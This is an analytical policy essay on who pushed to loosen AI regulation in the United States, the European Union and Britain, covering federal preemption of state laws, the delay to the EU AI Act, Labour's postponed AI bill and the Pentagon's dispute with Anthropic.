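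A few days before signing, Trump argued publicly that the United States needed a single rulebook to stay ahead in AI, and that nobody could expect a company to get fifty approvals whenever it wanted to do something. Companies had described the same problem in similar words in their comments on the Action Plan. Trump added a concern about foreign rivals, but he did not say that voters had asked for a single rulebook.

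The Republican governors of Florida and Utah objected to overriding state laws, as did most Democrats. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to cancel them. The timing also makes it less likely that Trump was trying to please voters. Congress had refused twice in six months to override state laws, once almost unanimously, and the next national election was eleven months away. If Trump believed voters wanted those laws overridden, he could have made Congress vote on it again closer to the election.

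### Utah and Colorado

The White House then turned to individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House and former Google employee, proposed a bill that would require large AI developers to publish plans for managing serious risks and protecting children. Early in 2026, the White House pressed him to drop it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* describes the bill as an early target of the administration's campaign against state AI rules.

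The source of the pressure is unusually clear in this case. The administration pressed Fiefia, a legislator of its own party in a state Trump had won by more than 20 points, to abandon a bill that mainly required disclosure. Nobody has produced evidence that his constituents asked him to do so. Companies may have privately encouraged the White House, but the request that reached Fiefia came from political leaders.

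Fiefia kept campaigning on AI and ran for the state Senate, attacking AI companies' political spending. He won his primary in June 2026 and told Axios that his focus on AI would not change in the Senate. Few people vote in state legislative primaries, and those who did may have chosen him for other reasons. But they were Republican primary voters, whom a Republican president might claim to speak for, and they nominated Fiefia even though he had defied the president on AI.

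Colorado relaxed its 2024 AI Act after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. The act regulated the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

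The lawsuits were probably not the only cause. Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur, had signed the original law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. Local technology companies had objected to it from the start, and the legislature had already delayed it once. Colorado's decision therefore followed pressure from nearly every elite source: a company, a federal department, a sceptical governor and a local industry.

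### The draft from Obernolte and Trahan

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill is harder to classify because it would have added federal safety rules while removing state ones. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, and part of a California law on labelling AI content.

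In exchange, the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, adds that these companies would have had to submit to outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. For a developer in a state with no AI law, these requirements would have been a large increase in regulation.

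The White House had asked for a federal standard that would preempt state laws, and Mitchell presents the draft as an answer to that request. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the sponsors' own reasons, including the need for uniform rules. Another reason was durability. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that policy on such a technology could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties". They sought from a bipartisan coalition the durability that others hope to get from independent regulators with fixed terms.

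Hardly anyone was satisfied with the bill. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, called preemption a generational mistake, and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

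ARI's advertisements are a small sign of what professionals thought voters wanted, since an advocacy group that advertises in a politician's home state expects people there to dislike what it attacks. But ARI is itself an organised interest with wealthy donors, and its campaign can't show that Trahan's constituents were upset before they saw the advertisements. Elites fought on both sides of preemption, and polls were more favourable to the side that wanted to keep state rules.

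The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a shorter version in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to press releases collected by Capitol Releases, the narrower preemption helped persuade Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

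Public criticism therefore moved the bill towards stricter rules, or at least towards leaving more state rules in place. The electoral argument predicts the opposite for the last months before a national election.

### Companies' own proposals for federal rules

By 2026, few large AI companies were asking governments not to regulate AI at all. In April, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed auditing a small number of the most capable models, using standards that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help develop. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI executives and investors, told Axios in June that it backed candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

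These statements could mean that the companies have changed their minds, that they want to influence rules they now think are inevitable, or that they will accept a federal law in exchange for the removal of state ones. The last explanation best fits the record of the companies that had asked for preemption in 2025. OpenAI had wanted frontier rules made in Washington since at least its letter about SB 1047, when there was no prospect of federal rules. A company that sincerely prefers one national standard and a company that wants to delay regulation would both have written that letter. Only the first would still support preemption if the federal rules were strict, and the mixed industry reaction to the June draft suggests that some companies do not.

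### How companies influence policy

A timeline of requests and decisions shows who got what they wanted, but not how they got it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how companies influence policy. They sorted the possible methods into 15 kinds, including lobbying, donations and hiring former officials.

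Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information that officials receive in 9. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others.

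The debate over preemption may be an example of agenda-setting. OpenAI and the General Catalyst Institute both called state AI laws a patchwork in their comments on the Action Plan, and Trump's December order used the same word. Describing the problem this way makes a single national rule look like the obvious solution and makes the rule's strictness a secondary question. But American businesses have complained about patchworks of state law for decades, including on privacy, so the shared wording does not prove that the order's language came from AI companies.

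Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody from industry, and their figures count how often experts mentioned a method rather than how often it works. They also use "capture" strictly. The veto of SB 1047 would count only if companies influenced Newsom and the bill would have served the public. Newsom disputed the second condition. Their examples of captured outcomes include weak federal policies that preempt state ones, a description that fits the 2025 moratorium fairly well. Whether it fits the FRONTIER Act depends on how the act's audits compare with what the states would otherwise have done.

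Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry organisations hiring 85% of them. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. American disclosure forms list the subject and the amount spent but not the position a lobbyist took, and some of this money went to lobbying on chips, energy or government contracts. The totals also include companies that ask for stricter rules, as Anthropic sometimes does.

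*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study therefore found little support for some scholars' fear that companies can control what regulators know just by burying them in technical comments. If companies have an advantage, it probably comes from meetings, personal connections and money rather than written comments.

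### Preemption after the November 2026 election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Giella, 2026), and almost at once began arguing about how to regulate AI. On 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate leader, asking them to make AI safety one of three priorities, alongside affordability and accountability (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He described the next two years as an audition before the presidential election and wanted Democrats to become the party that Americans trust on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create.

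Hickenlooper thinks voters will reward stricter regulation, and he has some evidence. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on testing frontier models.

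Like Trump in 2024, Democrats won on many issues, so their majority is not by itself a mandate for AI safety rules. But the timing of relaxation over the whole period does little to support the electoral argument. Trump repealed the Biden order just after an election, and the moratorium and the December order both came in a year with no national election. In September 2026, with the midterms approaching, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the vote concerned electricity costs. Only the veto of SB 1047 came shortly before a national election, and Newsom was not on the ballot.

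No federal law preempts state AI rules. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the past year's attempts to override them rely on the December order, a March 2026 White House framework that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The commission suggested that federal law already overrides measures such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC disputes the commission's authority to say so, and the courts have not settled the matter.

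The FRONTIER Act went to House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Trahan has already changed position. On 19 November her office published a revised outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, which it calls floor preemption. Companies would lose most of what they had wanted from a national standard, since a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

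Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will force a compromise on light regulation. Democrats can block the broad preemption the White House wants. Until one side gives way or the courts rule, states can keep enforcing their AI laws, but they risk a federal lawsuit and the loss of some broadband money.

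## Who asked for relaxation in the European Union and Britain

The American record could reflect the influence of super PACs and other campaign money more than anything specific to AI. Europe helps test this explanation because companies spend far less on elections there, and British law caps what parties may spend on a general election. Even so, the European Union postponed part of its AI law in 2026, and the British government has still not introduced the AI bill that Labour promised voters in 2024.

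### Requests to delay the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting CVs, marking school exams or assessing loan applications, were due to start in August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. A draft gave the new date as December 2027, according to *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025).

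For much of the year, companies had asked for a delay. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it has led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. Large American technology companies did most of the early lobbying, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies and associations, including Airbus, ASML, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, joined them with an open letter. Kroet (2025) reports in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that the signatories wanted a two-year pause for both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models.

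Some governments had asked for a delay before that letter appeared. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Poland suggested a pause at a ministerial meeting on 5 June and that the Czech Republic wanted a pause of at least two years. The Commission refused at first. By November, France and Germany wanted a one-year delay too. President Macron and Chancellor Merz welcomed the idea at a summit in Berlin the day before the Commission published its proposal.

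The ministers' stated reasons concerned companies and foreign competition. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, argued that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation while the United States and China were ahead. Karsten Wildberger, the German minister, wanted companies to build products first and deal with their safety afterwards. According to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*, Merz described looser data protection as a good offer to citizens as well as companies, but he was commenting on a different part of the package.

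Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote an influential report for the Commission in 2024 on Europe's weak competitiveness. In a speech a year later, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he said the Commission should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. Draghi had also spent eight years as president of the European Central Bank, one of the institutions most insulated from politics in the world, so experience of independent office evidently does not make an expert favour strict AI rules.

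The American government also applied pressure. According to Verdict (2025), its mission to the EU formally lobbied against a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and President Trump threatened tariffs over European digital laws. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times, quoted a senior EU official who said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. Officials also feared that Trump might start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence to Ukraine. The senior official's remark is unusually direct evidence that a foreign government had a part in the decision, though the official did not say which adjustments the Americans wanted.

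### How closely the proposal matched the requests

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal with companies' lobbying papers. The technology trade associations DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA had asked for a delay of at least 12 months after technical standards or guidance became available. Meta had asked the Commission to pause the Act altogether. The Good Lobby (2026), which also campaigns on lobbying, counted seven close matches among the eight changes the comparison covered, though several of the eight concern privacy law rather than AI.

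Both groups want to limit corporate lobbying, so they had a reason to look for matches between the draft and industry's demands. But the European AI Forum, an industry body, also welcomed the draft for meeting several long-standing demands, including later dates for the rules on high-risk systems.

The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists the same problem, along with late appointments of national authorities and of the bodies that check whether systems comply. Companies would struggle to show that they comply without finished standards, so some delay might have made sense even if no company had asked for it.

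The technology companies' requests explain one part of the proposal better than the late standards do. Under the Act, a company that decides its system isn't high-risk, even though it falls in a high-risk category, has to enter it in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this duty, which would have left outsiders with little means of checking such decisions. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for an end to mandatory registration, and Dot Europe, which also represents technology companies, had asked for this exemption.

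### Who objected, and what became law

Elected politicians were among the first to object to relaxing the rules. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped write the AI Act protested that the Commission was considering weaker rules for general-purpose models under American pressure (Fortune, 2025). In November, members from the left to the liberal centre signalled that they would vote against the Digital Omnibus. Far-right parties supported it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The two groups also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members since the 2024 European election, compared with one in the previous term.

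Those parties had won millions of votes, so their support is the closest the European record comes to a demand from voters, but it is weak evidence of one. Many people vote for the far right because of immigration, and the comparison offers no evidence that these parties' voters wanted to delay rules on CV-sorting software.

The final law, dated 24 July 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also strengthened the Commission's AI Office and banned apps that make fake nude images of people, a ban the Parliament had sought. ComplexDiscovery notes that the office's full enforcement role still began on schedule in August 2026.

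The company heads who signed the July letter got much of what they wanted for high-risk systems, but not the two-year pause for general-purpose models. The American government did not stop the code of practice either, and most major developers had signed it by September 2025. Rules for the most capable models were relaxed less than rules for ordinary business software. That is some reason to think European companies and governments, who worried about the cost to many firms, had more influence on the delay than the few frontier developers did.

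### An unelected body proposed the delay

National governments nominate the members of the European Commission, and the European Parliament approves them. Voters do not elect them, yet with few exceptions only the Commission can propose EU laws. The next European Parliament election was not due until 2029, and Macron could not stand again in 2027, so an approaching election seems unlikely to explain the decision.

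If the electoral argument is right, officials who do not need votes should resist pressure to relax the rules. The Commission resisted for some months and then gave way. The law firm Slaughter and May linked the reversal to intense business lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration, noting that the Commission had publicly ruled out a delay. Not needing votes did not shield the Commission from outside pressure. Friends of the Earth Europe found that 40% of the meetings held by commissioners' closest advisers, across all subjects, were with individual companies.

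The Commission, however, is a poor proxy for an independent regulator. A central bank has a narrow task and can usually refuse a head of government's request, whereas the Commission has to consider trade, growth and Ukraine as well as AI, and the Parliament can dismiss it. According to a Council press release of June 2026, the Commission's simplification packages, including the Digital Omnibus, followed a call from the EU's heads of government. An advocate of insulating regulators from politics could fairly reply that the EU never gave its AI rules the protection that central banks have.

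Two other EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, come closer to that model because they are independent authorities with a narrow task. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reports that they advised against one of the proposed changes because it would undermine accountability and public trust. However, they could only advise. Their response suggests that an insulated body's mandate matters at least as much as its distance from elections, and that the body needs the power to refuse a change.

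Distance from voters may also have made the relaxation easier to overlook. The Council of the EU says the Commission held three public consultations and a call for evidence before it acted. But Slaughter and May thought the proposal went much further than the September call for views had led people to expect. Citizens who replied in September would have had little chance to object to changes they had not seen, while lobbyists could keep arguing their case until the proposal appeared.

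The elected institutions also approved the delay, through the ministers of the member states and a majority of the Parliament. The European case is therefore evidence that insulation from voters is not enough to prevent relaxation, but it doesn't show that elected politicians would have done better alone.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto offered voters a stricter AI rule, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won a large majority that July. Ritchie quotes the pledge in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and argues that keeping it would be good politics as well as good policy.

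The government was expected to introduce a short bill soon afterwards. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, it would have required companies to submit their models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies frontier models. By February 2025 ministers had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest. One Labour source told the Guardian that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Another said there were still no firm proposals.

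The other reported reason for the delay was the new American administration. Tech Monitor attributed the delay to the government's wish to align with the United States, and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* repeated Labour sources' claim that ministers hoped to please Trump. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, was then drafting plans to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

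Officially, AI regulation remained a priority and ministers were refining their proposals. They also wanted to add copyright to what had been a narrow bill, which would set AI developers against musicians, writers and publishers. That dispute alone could have caused a long delay.

The British record differs from the European one in that no company heads signed an open letter asking the government to drop its bill. Instead, the sources described ministers' fears about what Washington and the companies would do. In these accounts, ministers were worried about investors and a foreign president, not about British voters, who, polls show, strongly favour AI regulation.

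The British government was still delaying its AI bill in 2026. That January, according to Westminster Brief, a Liberal Democrat peer complained in the House of Lords that the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill in the 18 months since its promise to legislate. The King's Speech that year, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, did not mention an AI bill, as IAPP noted.

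### Parliament asks for a law

By the time Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, Parliament was growing impatient. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee, which has members from both Houses, thought the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on national security. The committee's own concerns were mainly discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI systems.

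In a letter to a Commons committee that month, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote that public safety was the overriding priority and that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration (Narayan, 2026). Days later, the government restated in a written answer to the House of Lords that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach would leave little law aimed at the developers of frontier models, who were the subject of the manifesto promise.

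At Labour's party conference, Narayan gave another reason for waiting. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer Breese cites thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue developers who train on their work without a licence, but developers can buy licences, and copyright law does not address whether a model is safe.

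A second committee wanted rules for those developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The government has no legal power to inspect a model before release or to halt one, and developers have no duty to report incidents. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so the criticism came partly from the governing party. The committee also wanted a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable.

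*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the prime minister's exchange with a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and said some people at the leading AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

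Burnham still did not promise a bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he wants common international principles first and hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on them in November 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before and planned to speak to OpenAI's.

There is a reasonable case for this order, because the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese and a British law could not reach much of what they do. But the G20 includes the United States, and Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump had told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. If British legislation has to wait for an agreement that includes Trump, he could delay it indefinitely. Burnham acknowledged,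 however, that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the summit.

Burnham's move towards stricter safeguards also seems to have begun with elites. He credited the institute, the companies and other leaders. Voters may have influenced him indirectly, after a summer and autumn of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems, but he did not present his principles as a response to public demand.

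### Did ministers act on voters' wish for growth?

Ministers might have postponed the bill with voters in mind, even though voters had never asked for a delay. British wages and productivity had grown slowly for years, and the government had promised to change that. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Narayan, 2025), the minister presented AI policy as a way to bring growth, jobs and investment. *Guardrails for growth* cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy. A minister who believed such figures could sincerely think that voters would forgive the lack of a safety bill more readily than continued slow growth.

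The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Ministers delayed the bill in the first months of a five-year parliament, which seems an odd time to try to please voters quickly. Data centres take years to build, so a government that wanted to show results at the next election would have needed to attract investors early.

The two motives can also combine. A company may warn that it will invest elsewhere, and the minister may give way only because they expect voters to care about jobs and growth. The electoral argument would then be partly right, although the request came from an elite and the voters were pressing for prosperity, not for weaker safety rules.

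Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the explanations.

| Evidence | Ministers served voters' wish for growth | Ministers gave way to companies or Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers from before the delay | Polling and estimates of the bill's effect on growth | Notes of objections from companies or American officials |
| Choice of rules to relax | Rules that cost British businesses most | Rules that the companies or Washington dislike most |
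| Voters come to care more about safety than growth | The government introduces the bill | The government keeps delaying |
| Companies and Washington drop their objections | The bill still waits if ministers think it would slow growth | The bill moves forward, even if voters' views have not changed |

The government has not published the private papers, which would be the most useful evidence. British ministers do publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, but they usually describe the subject in only a few words.

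The government's choice of which rules to relax is slight evidence that the pressure came from the companies and Washington. It postponed a bill aimed at a handful of developers, most of them foreign, while laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights continued to apply to the many British businesses that use AI. A government concerned only with growth might have started with those broader laws. But breaking a promise to legislate is much easier than repealing a law, and the same few developers control much of the investment that ministers wanted.

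The reasons reported so far for the 2025 delay point more directly to Washington and the companies than to voters. But those reasons come mostly from anonymous Labour sources, who may have found it more comfortable to blame Trump than their colleagues' doubts about the bill. The next year could provide a better test, because some AI companies now accept that governments should intervene, while Trump remains opposed. If Burnham introduces a bill before the G20 summit, Washington's objections were probably not decisive. If he keeps waiting although both the companies and the public want rules, those objections become the more likely explanation.

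## Security officials as a source of both looser and tighter rules

European ministers who wanted to delay the AI Act complained that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. American officials make a similar argument about China, but they worry about military power as well as trade. They argue that safety rules slow American developers and let Chinese developers, who do not have to follow them, catch up. Because AI helps with weapons, intelligence and hacking, a country that loses its lead in AI may also lose its military advantage. On this view, a rule that prevents accidents at home can still leave the country in more danger.

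The argument that safety rules would let China take the lead is stronger for some rules than for others. A two-year ban on training larger models could plausibly have that effect. A month of testing before release could do so only if America's lead were already very short, and publishing a safety plan takes hardly any time. The argument also assumes that China won't restrain its own developers, and that a more powerful American model is an advantage even if foreign spies can steal it.

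The argument doesn't depend on pressure from voters, most of whom choose caution even when pollsters mention China. A government might announce strict rules while its lead looks comfortable, then drop them when a rival closes the gap. That would be time inconsistency even though no election caused it, and a regulator with a fixed term could reason the same way as a minister.

### Who has made the argument in office

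The best-known early version of this argument is Vance (2025), *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*. The American vice president said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. CyberScoop (2025) took the speech as a sign that competition with China and innovation would come before safety.

Much of Vance's case against regulation was economic. He warned that excessive rules could kill a young industry, and suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect their position. But he promised tighter controls to keep American AI and chips from authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for surveillance. The same foreign threat can therefore justify looser rules on how companies build AI and stricter rules on who may have it.

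In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made the military argument more directly. It opened with a statement from President Trump that global technological dominance was "a national security imperative", and its first policy section was about removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan directed federal agencies to find and repeal rules that could hinder AI, including environmental ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025). Trump presented it at an event hosted by the All-In Podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts, and the Hill & Valley Forum, a network of technology investors and politicians.

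Sacks also signed the plan, along with Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, according to Chiang's online copy. The table also includes Vance and the two people who led the Defense Department's AI policy in 2026.

| Official | Office | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Vice president | Marine, venture capitalist, senator |
| Marco Rubio | Secretary of state and acting national security adviser | Senator |
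| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Technology executive, venture capitalist |
| Michael Kratsios | White House science and technology adviser | Technology investment, AI company executive, official in Trump's first term |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | National Guard officer, television presenter |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research | Uber executive |

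None of the six had spent a whole career in the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and four had worked in technology or invested in it. Rubio, Hegseth and Michael held security posts, but they were political appointees. Companies also use the argument. OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked for federal preemption in 2025. The argument can still be right even if it suits investors, and career officials may have made it first in private briefings. But the public record mostly shows politicians and former investors making it.

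### Fewer limits on military AI

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, applied this reasoning to its own safeguards in January 2026, when Hegseth set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy treated "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as obstacles, and required contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

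The board can waive anything short of a statute, and many of the American military's safeguards are its own policies. One directive, for example, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it uses them. The board could in principle waive that directive without asking Congress.

Security bodies have also been exempt from civilian AI laws from the start. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted AI for exclusively military purposes, and national governments widened the exemption to defence and national security during the negotiations. Their legal ground was that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Bodies exempt from one law can still be subject to other rules. In October 2024 the Biden administration gave American security agencies their own AI framework, which banned them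 from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause conflicted with Anthropic's terms for its Claude models. The Defense Department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

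Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

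In court, the government's argument was mainly about trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a real prospect that Anthropic would add new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a department that did not trust a supplier could stop buying from it. A formal label went much further because it damaged the company's reputation and could lead other customers to exclude it.

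Both sides also appealed to safety. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions could compromise military operations, and Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that such a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. At the hearing in May, Katsas and another judge had treated AI's unpredictability as a reason to defer to the Pentagon (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), though it could equally be a reason to keep AI out of autonomous weapons.

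The courts have reached different conclusions, partly because Hegseth made the two designations under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

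Anthropic's limits were contract terms, so removing them would not loosen a government rule. But no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and a supplier's terms are one of the few limits from outside the military. Hegseth was trying to remove a safety limit, and nobody has shown that voters asked him to. People in the seven-country experiment were no less cautious about warfare than about other uses of AI.

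It is less clear that military professionals wanted the limits gone. The Pentagon had used Claude with restrictions for well over a year before Hegseth's memorandum. Its continued interest in Anthropic suggests that some people there would have accepted a compromise, but they may have wanted the best available model while still objecting to its terms.

### Early access to powerful models

In April 2026, a month after Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk, the company announced that its new Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. A tool like this could help criminals or foreign spies break into hospitals, banks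 and government networks, but it could also help defenders repair those networks if they got access before the attackers did.

The White House soon considered giving intelligence agencies a role. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a New York Times report from early May about a possible review of new models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, would oversee the review with the director of national intelligence and the White House's cyber office. The day after the report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

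President Trump called off a signing ceremony for a similar order on 21 May because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Concern about losing that lead therefore worked against a measure meant to protect national security. Trump signed a revised order less than two weeks later.

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs security and economic officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Developers can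 refuse, and the order prohibits using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

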